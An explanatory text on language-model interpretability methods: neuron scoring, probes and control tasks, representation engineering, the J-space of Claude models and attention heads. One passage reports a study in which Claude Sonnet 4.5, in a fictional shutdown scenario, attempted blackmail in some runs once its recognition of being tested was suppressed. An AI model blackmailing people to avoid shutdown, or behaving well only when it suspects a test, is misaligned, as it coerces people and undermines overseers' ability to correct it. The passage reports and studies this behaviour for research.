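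The t statistic corrects for spread, but it grows with the number of sentences. If a neuron's mean activations on 1,000 apologies and 1,000 other sentences differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, t is about 4.5. With normally distributed activations, a randomly chosen apology would activate the neuron more than a randomly chosen other sentence only 56% of the time. A large t is evidence that a difference exists, but the neuron could still be a poor detector.

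AP depends only on the order of the sentences, so differences in scale don't affect it. But it gives a low score to S, which reliably responds weakly to apologies. To find such neurons, a researcher has to reverse the order and calculate AP again, which would give S a perfect score.

AP also depends on how common the concept is in the test set. Suppose a neuron exceeds some cut-off on every apology and on 1% of other sentences. In a set of 100 apologies and 100 other sentences, 100 of the roughly 101 sentences above the cut-off are apologies. In a collection of emails where one sentence in 1,000 is an apology, the same neuron exceeds the cut-off on about ten other sentences for every apology. If someone used it to detect apologies in those emails, about 91% of the sentences it flagged would not be apologies.

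Sajjad and colleagues describe another score, from work by Mu and Andreas. It is the number of sentences that have both the concept and an activation above a cut-off, divided by the number that have at least one of the two. Neuron P scores 0.6 with a cut-off of 4.5 and 0.5 with a cut-off of 7, so the researcher has to justify the cut-off as well as the score.

### Lucky neurons

If we test every neuron, some will score well by chance. Four apologies and six other sentences can be ranked in 210 patterns, and only one puts all the apologies first. A neuron whose activations are unrelated to apologies has a 1 in 210 chance of a perfect AP. The largest model that Suau and colleagues studied has 414,720 units. If they were all independent of one another and of the concept, about 1,975 would score perfectly. Ten of the 210 patterns score at least 0.83, so about 19,750 units would score at least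 as well as neuron P.

Using more sentences solves most of this problem. With ten apologies and ten other sentences, the same numbers as in the false-belief localizer, only about two of the 414,720 units would score perfectly by chance. With 100 of each, there are more than $10^{58}$ patterns, so a perfect score by chance is practically impossible. Real neurons are correlated, which doesn't change the expected number of perfect scores by chance but does make them tend to occur in groups, so ten similar neurons at the top of the ranking may reflect a single coincidence.

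The researcher can also keep some sentences out of the search and use them only to test the neurons it selects. If the 1,975 lucky neurons were tested on four new apologies and six new controls, about nine would score perfectly again, and a third set would probably eliminate those too. Held-out sentences also give a fairer estimate for neurons that really do respond to apologies. The search selects neurons whose scores happened to come out high, so even these neurons will usually score somewhat lower on new sentences.

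Shuffling the labels shows how high the best score in the whole search would be by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "apology" and "other", scores every neuron again, and records the highest score. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of these highest scores is a suitable threshold for the real search. The activations stay the same, so the threshold accounts for correlations between neurons. With only ten sentences, at least one neuron would score perfectly in nearly every shuffle, so no real score could exceed the threshold. The researcher would know from this that the stimulus set is too small.

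These checks can't detect a confound. If the apologies contain "please" more often than the controls do, a neuron that responds to "please" will score higher than it does with shuffled labels, and it will also score well on held-out sentences from the same source.

### Expert units in ten models

Suau and colleagues use the term "expert unit" for a unit that detects a concept with high AP. They examined ten models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLM families. Their units are the output coordinates of four linear layers in each transformer block, two in the attention part and two in the feed-forward part, so only some of the units correspond to MLP neurons.

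They tested 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and 100 to 1,000 negative sentences that didn't. Of these, 1,344 were "sense" concepts, such as "chair" meaning a seat, whose negative sentences lacked the word. The other 297 were "homograph" concepts, whose negative sentences contained the same word with another meaning, such as "chair" meaning a professorship. A unit that responds to the word "chair" in any meaning could score perfectly on the sense concept but not on the homograph. Only the homograph concepts therefore have something like Wilam's set B.

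In RoBERTa-L, a model with 355 million parameters, almost every sense concept had a unit with an AP above 0.90, while the best scores for homographs varied widely. This suggests that many expert units for sense concepts respond largely to words. The number of concepts with an expert unit also depended heavily on the threshold. Suau and colleagues chose 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homographs:

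| Model | Parameters | Sense concepts detected | Homographs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-B | 110 million | 14 of 1,344 | 17 of 297 |
| BERT-L | 330 million | 101 of 1,344 | 17 of 297 |
| GPT2-S | 117 million | 24 of 1,344 | 4 of 297 |
| GPT2-L | 774 million | 202 of 1,344 | 10 of 297 |
| RoBERTa-L | 355 million | 197 of 1,344 | 15 of 297 |

Suau and colleagues conclude from such counts that models acquire homographs less well. But the counts are hard to compare because the two thresholds differ, and BERT-B even detected a larger share of homographs than of sense concepts. The wide spread of the best scores in RoBERTa-L is better evidence for the conclusion.

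At a threshold of 0.95, the median sense concept in RoBERTa-L had seven expert units out of 221,184. In GPT2-L, the wider feed-forward layers detected about 3.5 times as many concepts as the wider attention layers, and more than ten times as many as either type of narrower layer. Size explains part of the gap with the narrower layers, since a wide feed-forward layer has four times as many coordinates as a narrow one. Early layers detected more sense concepts than late ones, but few homographs had expert units in the first blocks, which makes sense if a model has to process the context before it can distinguish two meanings of a word.

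The search takes little compute. Suau and colleagues estimate that one GPU would need 6.15 hours to run BERT-B on the sentences for all 1,641 concepts, or about 14 seconds per concept. They also generated text about a concept by setting the values of its expert units.

Suau and colleagues report that the number of concepts with expert units predicts a model's "generalization", with an $r^2$ of 0.833. By this they mean performance on standard language tasks, not whether a unit for "chair" still detects chairs in new sentences. The correlation is weaker evidence than the $r^2$ suggests, because it rests on at most five models and they chose the thresholds to maximise it. Thresholds chosen on one set of tasks agreed closely with those chosen on another, but they used the same few models for both sets.

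### Comparing whole sets of expert units

Researchers can also compare the expert units of two concepts. Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units for each concept and divided the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one. In RoBERTa-L, "chair" as a seat had an overlap of 0.46 with "table" and 0.36 with "bed". "Chair" as a professorship overlapped most with "fellow" (0.37) and "director" (0.30), excluding the homograph concept built from the two meanings of "chair". Two random lists of this length would have an overlap of about 0.005.

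The top 1% is about 2,200 units, though, and the median concept had only seven units with an AP of at least 0.95. Most units on these lists are therefore mediocre detectors, so the overlaps are better evidence of how the model arranges concepts across many units than of what any one unit represents.

*ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) used such overlaps to compare language models with people. It found expert units for everyday concepts such as "cat" in the Pythia models, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training, and treated two concepts as similar if their lists of units overlapped. These similarities agreed with human judgements about as well as people agreed with one another, and better than similarities from word or sentence embeddings did. The paper also reports that the results were stable across models and datasets.

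A recognisable hierarchy of categories was already present by training step 4,000 of 143,000, and it disappeared when Fedzechkina and colleagues randomly reassigned concepts to categories. But the lists of units still changed a lot from one checkpoint to the next before step 36,000. The similarities between concepts can evidently stabilise before the sets of neurons associated with them do.

Larger models had more expert units per concept but did not agree much better with people. Even the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, did very well, and Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be too easy to distinguish the models. "Dog" and "cat" had more units in common than "dog" and "animal". This could be because sentences about dogs and cats contain similar words, and people's judgements may partly reflect the same associations. The advantage over word embeddings is some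 evidence that the shared units reflect more than these associations.

Which layers contain the most expert units depends on the AP threshold. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, a threshold of 0.5 gives more expert units in later feed-forward layers, while 0.9 gives more in earlier ones, as Suau and colleagues had found. Two studies that use different thresholds could therefore reach opposite conclusions about where a model represents concepts. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not activate the units either, so their results don't show whether the units affect what the model writes.

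### The interpretability illusion

Even a high score on many sentences can mislead if all the sentences come from one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, started from neurons instead of concepts. Their neurons were the 768 output coordinates of BERT's final layer, recorded at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They took 624,712 sentences from four datasets and, for each neuron, looked at the ten from each dataset that activated it most.

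Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that described historical events and began with a date. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions could reasonably have called it a neuron for song titles.

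Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were the ten that most activated a neuron or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but only 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The top sentences for random directions in the activation space contained patterns 82% of the time, so single neurons were no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons.

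Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and a simple classifier can tell the datasets apart. Within a region, sentences about similar things lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Annotators' readiness to see patterns also contributes, since some found nearly three times as many per set as others.

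AP has the same problem, because it measures a neuron's responses only on the sentences in the test. If a researcher labelled song questions on Quora, neuron 221 might get an excellent AP, and it would then score similarly on held-out Quora questions.

MLP neurons might look more meaningful than random directions, because a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately. The output coordinates in this study lack such a function, so it's unsurprising that random directions looked just as meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believe the illusion occurs there too, but they did not run the experiment on MLP neurons.

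They also found that some neurons do behave consistently. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, they checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose through five levels. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four. If the datasets were independent and the order random, fewer than one pair in a million would do so in all four. But the tokens with the most such neurons included "can", "is" and "are", which are very different from the concepts most researchers want to find.

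### Three ways to respond

One response is to use more varied stimuli. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and a researcher could score a neuron separately on emails, novels and transcripts and keep the lowest score. Testing small changes to a prompt may also help. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports on 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and suggests that neurons that look mixed on a single prompt can become interpretable across several minimally different ones. No collection of texts covers everything a model might read, so a claim about an apology neuron should always name the kinds of text used to test it.

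Another response is to study learned features instead of ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. They usually label features by looking at the texts that activate them, so the same illusion can occur. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" that responded as expected and made the model's output sadder when set to a high value. But it describes many other features whose labels matched neither the texts that activated them nor their effect on the output.

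It isn't clear that learned features are better than well-chosen neurons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues say that nobody had systematically compared how well neurons and learned features distinguish concepts, and propose a score based on the distance between a neuron's activation distributions for different concepts. In the 2026 journal version of *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina and colleagues report that overlaps between sets of expert units matched human judgements of similarity between concepts better than sparse-autoencoder features did. Learned features could still be better at detecting or controlling a single concept.

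The last remedy is to score several neurons together. Sajjad and colleagues point out that ranking neurons one at a time misses groups that represent a concept together. For example, one neuron might respond to apologies and complaints, and another to apologies and thanks. Each would get a mediocre AP for apologies, but the two together would identify them well. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched for more than 100 features in seven models, using classifiers limited to a few neurons. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to higher-level features of the context.

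In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward modules, called "experts" (unrelated to expert units). Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) found that neurons in these modules respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary feed-forward blocks, and that the difference grows as the model uses a smaller share of its modules per token. Single-neuron scores may therefore work better in these models than in the older ones on which researchers developed them.

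## Reading a concept from many neurons: probes and contrast directions

A neuron can help detect apologies even if its own activation is unrelated to them. Suppose neuron A's activation equals the politeness of a text, plus 2 if the text is an apology, while neuron B's activation equals the politeness alone. B is useless as a detector by itself, and A is mediocre if politeness varies a lot. But A minus B is 2 for every apology and 0 for every other text. Researchers find such combinations by training a probe, which assigns a weight to each neuron, or by computing a direction from the contrast between the neurons' activations on two sets of texts.

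### Training a linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation vector into a probability for each label:

$$p(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b).$$

Here $h$ is the vector that text $x$ produces at one layer and one token, $W$ has a row of weights for each label, and $b$ has a constant for each label. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. With two labels, the formula reduces to

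$$p(\text{apology}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+c)}},$$

where $w$ is the difference between the two rows of $W$ and $c$ is the difference between the two constants. For neurons A and B, $w=(3,-3)$ and $c=-3$ give every apology a probability of 0.95 and every other text a probability of 0.05.

The researcher runs the labelled texts through the model once and saves the vector at the chosen token after every layer. They then train a separate probe for each layer and measure its accuracy on held-out texts. The same procedure works on the output of a single attention head, and comparing probe accuracy across heads is one way to choose which to use for steering.

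With the apology prompts, accuracy should start at chance, because the embedding of "sorry" is the same in every prompt. It can rise only after attention heads have moved information about the incident to that token. A later rise is harder to interpret, because the heads may have moved more information there, or an MLP may have rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear probe can read.

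High accuracy still doesn't show that the model uses the information, as in Millière and Buckner's pond example. It may not even show that the model itself recognised apologies, since a powerful probe can learn to do some of the recognising.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For probes that identify parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "walk" might always be labelled a preposition. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

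Suppose a large probe scores 0.92 on the real task and 0.85 on the control task, and a linear probe scores 0.90 and 0.60 (invented numbers). Their probe selectivities are 0.07 and 0.30. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but it can memorise arbitrary labels almost as well as it identifies real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

Hewitt and Liang found almost this pattern in ELMo, a recurrent language model:

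| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 elements | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 elements | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 elements to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made memorising much harder. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

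Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has to keep one label in the control task. A lookup table is therefore the best possible solution to the control task, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped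 substantially when the same probes were applied to a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and low selectivity may be partly due to the model representing words very distinctly.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But a probe meant to detect apologies could have high selectivity even if it detects "please" instead, so researchers still need to choose stimuli that rule out such confounds.

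The apology prompts all end in the same word, so they would need a different control task. The researcher could label each incident at random, so that, for example, every prompt about the bent hinge counts as positive whether or not anyone apologises, and then test the probe on new prompts about the same incidents. A simpler precaution is to put all prompts about one incident in either the training set or the test set, because memorising incidents then can't help the probe on the real task.

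### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses the information by removing it and observing the model's predictions. To remove whatever a vector $x$ contains along a direction $v$, one subtracts its projection:

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{x\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

Removing one direction is often not enough, because another probe may find the same information along a different one. Researchers therefore train a probe, remove its direction, and repeat with a new probe on what remains until linear probes do no better than guessing. If the model's predictions hardly change afterwards, the model probably didn't depend on the information in a form that linear probes can detect. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's high accuracy on a property did not mean that the model used that property to predict words.

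Removal can also erase too much, as neurons A and B show. The probe's direction is $(1,-1)$. Removing it gives both neurons the average of their two values, which is the politeness plus 1 for an apology. This average still contains some information about apologies, so a second probe would find the direction $(1,1)$. Removing that direction too leaves both neurons at zero, which erases the politeness as well. If the model then writes worse apologies, the missing politeness could be the reason. Removing the same number of random directions is a useful control for the damage done by removing directions in general, but it can't separate the effect of losing apology from the effect of losing politeness.

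### Why probe weights are a poor guide to neurons

Picking the neurons with the largest probe weights is an unreliable way to find the important ones. In the example, A and B have equally large weights, 3 and −3, although B's activation is unrelated to apologies. B gets a large weight because subtracting its activation cancels the part of A's activation that comes from politeness. Weights also depend on scale, since a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same influence on the probe's output.

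Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking units (the 768 output coordinates of a layer) in multilingual BERT. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second chose units one by one, by how much each improved a probe that assumes normally distributed activations (the "Gaussian" probe). The third used no probe and sorted units by how much their mean activations differed between values of an attribute, such as past and present tense. They tested 13 grammatical attributes across nine languages and three layers, for a total of 156 combinations.

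Researchers usually judge such a ranking by the accuracy of a probe trained on only the top units. Antverg and Belinkov show that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own top units. The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity, so part of its accuracy came from memorising words.

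They then changed the top units and looked at which word the model predicted. A change in tense succeeded if "makes" became "made", and failed if it became "prepared" or "and". Setting units to zero did little. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. Moving the units towards their mean for the other value, with larger steps for higher-ranked units, worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 units by difference of means produced the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases, and some error in 49%. Zeroing the same 50 units gave 0% and 1%.

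The difference of means usually picked the most effective units. For Spanish number in layer 12, its ranking had a 40% success rate with 80 units, compared with 23% for the linear probe's ranking with 150 units and 16% for the Gaussian ranking with 140. But the linear probe's ranking did slightly better for English tense in that layer (51% against 46%, though with twice as many units), and the two rankings were about equal in another multilingual model, XLM-R.

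The design of the comparison also favours the difference of means. Each unit moves in proportion to the difference between its two means, so choosing the units with the largest differences gives the largest total change for a given number of units. This may be why the ranking also caused the most unwanted errors. The result is still useful for steering, because the simplest ranking found influential units without any training.

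### Representation engineering

Changing the top units by their mean differences is nearly the same as steering along a direction in the full activation space. Zou and colleagues developed this approach and called it representation engineering. Their procedure for finding a direction, linear artificial tomography, is named after brain imaging and follows the same steps: designing a stimulus and a task, recording the activity, and fitting a linear model to it.

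For a concept, they put each stimulus into a template that asks about it, such as "Consider the amount of happiness in the following", and end with the unfinished sentence "The amount of happiness is". For a behavior, such as being honest, they give the model the same text under two opposite instructions. When they left out the template in a test on judging which of two scenarios was more pleasant, accuracy fell greatly.

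By default, Zou and colleagues record at the last token of the template. The token for the concept's own name also worked well in middle layers. They then pair the stimuli, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and find the first principal component of the differences $d_i$. This is the direction $v$ of length 1 along which the differences vary most:

$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\sum_i (v\cdot d_i)^2.$$

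Standard software for this calculation first subtracts the average of the $d_i$, which would remove the concept if every difference ran from "dishonest" to "honest". Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. They typically need only 5 to 128 stimuli. The calculation doesn't determine which end of the direction is "honest", so they use a few labelled examples to choose the sign. They also use these examples to choose the best layer.

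The value $v\cdot h$ then measures the concept in a new text, and adding $\beta v$ to the activations steers the model. Zou and colleagues tried both on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with two sizes of the chat model Llama 2:

| Method | 7 billion parameters (% correct) | 13 billion parameters (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice of answer | 31.0 | 35.9 |
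| Asking the model to rate each answer's truth | 32.2 | 50.3 |
| Choosing the answer that scores highest on $v\cdot h$ | 55.0–58.9 | 49.6–54.2 |
| Steering with a fixed direction | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Steering with a direction recomputed for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |

Reading the direction was far more accurate than the smaller model's own answers, but hardly better than asking the larger model. Steering with a fixed direction helped only a little. Running each input under both a truthful and an untruthful instruction and adding the difference produced large gains, but it takes more than three times as much computation.

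Zou and colleagues conclude from the gap in accuracy between reading and answering that the models often give answers they internally represent as false. This is possible, but separating true answers from false ones again shows only that the information is present. Their detectors also did not reliably distinguish a behaviour from text on a related topic. The lie detector responded when a model discussed whether a claim would arouse suspicion, and a detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs.

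### Three directions from the same texts

A researcher with paired texts can compute a direction in at least three ways: the first principal component of the differences, the plain average of the differences, or the weights of a linear probe. The average of the differences is simply the difference of means, calculated for every neuron at once. If the activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best probe weights are

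$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}m,$$

where $m$ is the difference of means. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the weights along directions that vary for other reasons. If the activations vary equally in all directions, $w$ and $m$ point the same way. The principal component joins them if the two texts in each pair differ mainly in the concept.

Neurons A and B show what happens otherwise. Suppose that apologies and other texts are equally polite on average:

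| Method | Direction (A, B) | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | Raises A only |
| Probe weights | (0.71, −0.71) | Raises A and lowers B |
| Principal component, texts in each pair equally polite | (1, 0) | Raises A only |
| Principal component, politeness differs within pairs by a standard deviation of 2 | (0.85, 0.53) | Raises A and B |

The probe detects apologies perfectly, but adding its weights would lower B, the neuron for politeness, which no real apology does. The difference of means matches how apologies change the activations. Removing the difference of means also works better here than removing the probe direction, because it sets A to zero in one step and leaves the politeness in B intact. The principal component depends on the quality of the pairs. Politeness raises both neurons equally, so its direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the principal component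 in the last row is closer to this than to (1, 0). If politeness varied enormously within the pairs, the principal component would point almost entirely towards politeness.

The difference of means also depends on how well the texts are matched. If the apologies were more polite by 1 on average, the difference would become $(3,1)$ before scaling, and steering with it would add politeness. The probe would still compute A minus B and detect apologies perfectly. So when texts are imperfectly matched, a probe may well be better for detection, even if it steers badly.

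Zou and colleagues compared such directions using scenarios that were more or less pleasant for the person in them. To test steering, they had the 13-billion-parameter model continue 250 half-finished scenarios, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and checked whether a sentiment classifier rated the first continuation as more positive. They also removed each direction and measured the drop in accuracy. The weights of a logistic-regression probe gave the highest detection accuracy but changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The difference of means did best across detection, steering and removal, and the principal component also did well. The comparison covered one concept in one model from 2023, and sentiment is only a rough stand-in for how pleasant a scenario is. But the result agrees with Antverg and Belinkov's, and the example shows how it can happen.

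All these methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version, in which some features are linear, from a strong version, in which all are. They find much more support for the weak version. They also warn that adding several directions at once can have unintended effects, because one direction may strengthen or cancel another.

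### Chunks of population activity

Another idea borrowed from psychology is chunking, people's tendency to group things that often occur together, such as the letters of a familiar word. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to the activity of recurrent networks and language models. Under the "reflection hypothesis", when a pattern recurs in the text, a pattern also recurs in the activity of a population of neurons.

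One way to find such a chunk is to average the activity a word evokes over many occurrences. A follow-up, *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025), found that two occurrences of "cheese" evoked similar activity even when the tokenizer split them differently, and that "ingredient" evoked less similar activity. The chunks predicted a concept's presence better than single sparse autoencoder features did. The method also worked on small models with other designs, including the recurrent model RWKV and the state-space model Mamba.

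That comparison sets a whole population against one feature at a time, so the population might do better even if chunking contributed nothing. Comparing chunks with a linear probe or a difference of means over the same neurons would be a harder test. Grafting a word's chunk into the activity, or freezing it, also altered the text the model generated. To show that chunks give control, the text would have to change in the intended way more often than it does with a random pattern of the same size. *Discovering Chunks* describes the approach as an initial proof of concept and lists chunks that span several tokens as one of the open problems.

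### The J-space

A contrast direction shows how activations change when a concept is in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead look for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word. They study Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the results through global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The workspace can hold only a little information at a time. The researchers ask whether anything in a language model plays this role, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

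Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If one slightly changes the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the final layer changes at that token and later ones. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian, and the lens averages it over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

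Multiplying $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The averaging matters because a direction that leads to "rugby" in only one prompt may reflect that prompt more than a general tendency to output "rugby".

There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of these directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the vectors built by adding a small number of J-lens directions, usually at most 25, without subtracting any. The part of the activations that lies in the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of their variance.

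They test the directions by swapping the amounts of two concepts in the activations. When Sonnet 4.5 has to think of a sport and name it, the direction for "soccer" is strong just before the answer. Swapping "soccer" with "rugby" makes the model answer "rugby". Swapping can also change the answer when neither word appears in the text. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

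One experiment bears directly on contrast directions. Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each concept from the activations after "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts, which is a difference of means. They split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest, scaled both to the same size, and used each part for swaps:

| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers |
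|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector (6–7% of its variance) | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

When they held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values, even the remainder's 5% fell to zero. So most of a contrast direction may consist of activity that accompanies a concept without influencing what the model reports about it. If so, most of a large steering vector could have no useful effect or could have unintended effects.

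This test favors the J-lens, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words and the test measures which word the model produces. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a fairer test. On these questions, the J-space part of a difference-of-means vector for the intermediate concept changed the answer in 61% of trials, while the rest of the vector changed it in 28%. The J-space part again accounted for only 10–15% of the variance.

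The J-space doesn't control everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The swap reliably changed what the model said about the language, but it wouldn't have worked for someone who wanted the model to write French.

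They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token in a band of layers. The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on questions with an intermediate step to nearly zero and badly damaged translation and summaries, but it barely affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. These results are more mixed than Anthropic's summary of the research, which says Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

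Gurnee and colleagues tested a more targeted removal in a fictional scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. It still refused in most runs, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

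The comparison with the brain is looser than the paper's title suggests. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has no clearly separate input processors and no recurrent loops through which a workspace could send information back. But they found a possible counterpart to the "ignition" that the theory predicts, a sudden commitment to one interpretation. When they blended the embeddings of two country names, activations in early layers reflected the mixture roughly in proportion, but from about 38% of the way through the model, they settled near those for one country or the other.

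Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the research was still changing during their exchanges with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the experiments, but it also means their commentary is not an independent replication.

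The main difficulty with steering is reliability. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the answer matching the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept's direction was weak before the swap. One possible cause is that the J-lens has directions only for single tokens. A concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and the model's representation of it may not lie along either word's direction.

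## Finding and steering attention heads

Researchers can study whole attention heads instead of neurons or directions. A language model with seven or eight billion parameters has only about a thousand heads, so testing every one is practical. Each head's attention weights show which tokens it took information from, and many researchers at first treated those weights as an explanation of the model's output.

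### What an attention map records

When a head matches the query vector $q_i$ of one token against the key vector $k_j$ of another, it gets a score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$z_{i,j}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{i,j}=\frac{e^{z_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{z_{i,m}}}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Papers usually write the operation for all tokens at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where the rows of $V$ are the value vectors that the head averages.

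Suppose the scores at "is" in "The capital of France is" are 3 for "France", 1 for "capital" and 0 for the other three tokens. The weights are then about 0.78 for "France", 0.11 for "capital" and 0.04 for each of the others. An attention map is the table of such weights, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to.

The map leaves out the value vectors, which determine what information the head moves. If "capital" and "France" had the same value vector, the head would add the same vector to the residual stream however it divided its weight between them. If the value vector for "France" were close to zero, a weight of 0.78 on that token would have almost no effect. Many heads also put much of their weight on an attention sink, a token (often the first one) that receives attention without carrying content the task needs.

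### Do attention weights explain an output?

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers came to doubt attention maps. Early studies found heads that linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", or pronouns to the people they referred to. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing high-attention tokens often changed little, while removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused a complete failure.

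Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace the same year. As Kadem and Zheng describe it, they distinguished an explanation's plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) from its faithfulness (whether it describes what the model uses). An attention map in which a sentiment classifier attends to emotional words is plausible, but only an intervention can show that it is faithful.

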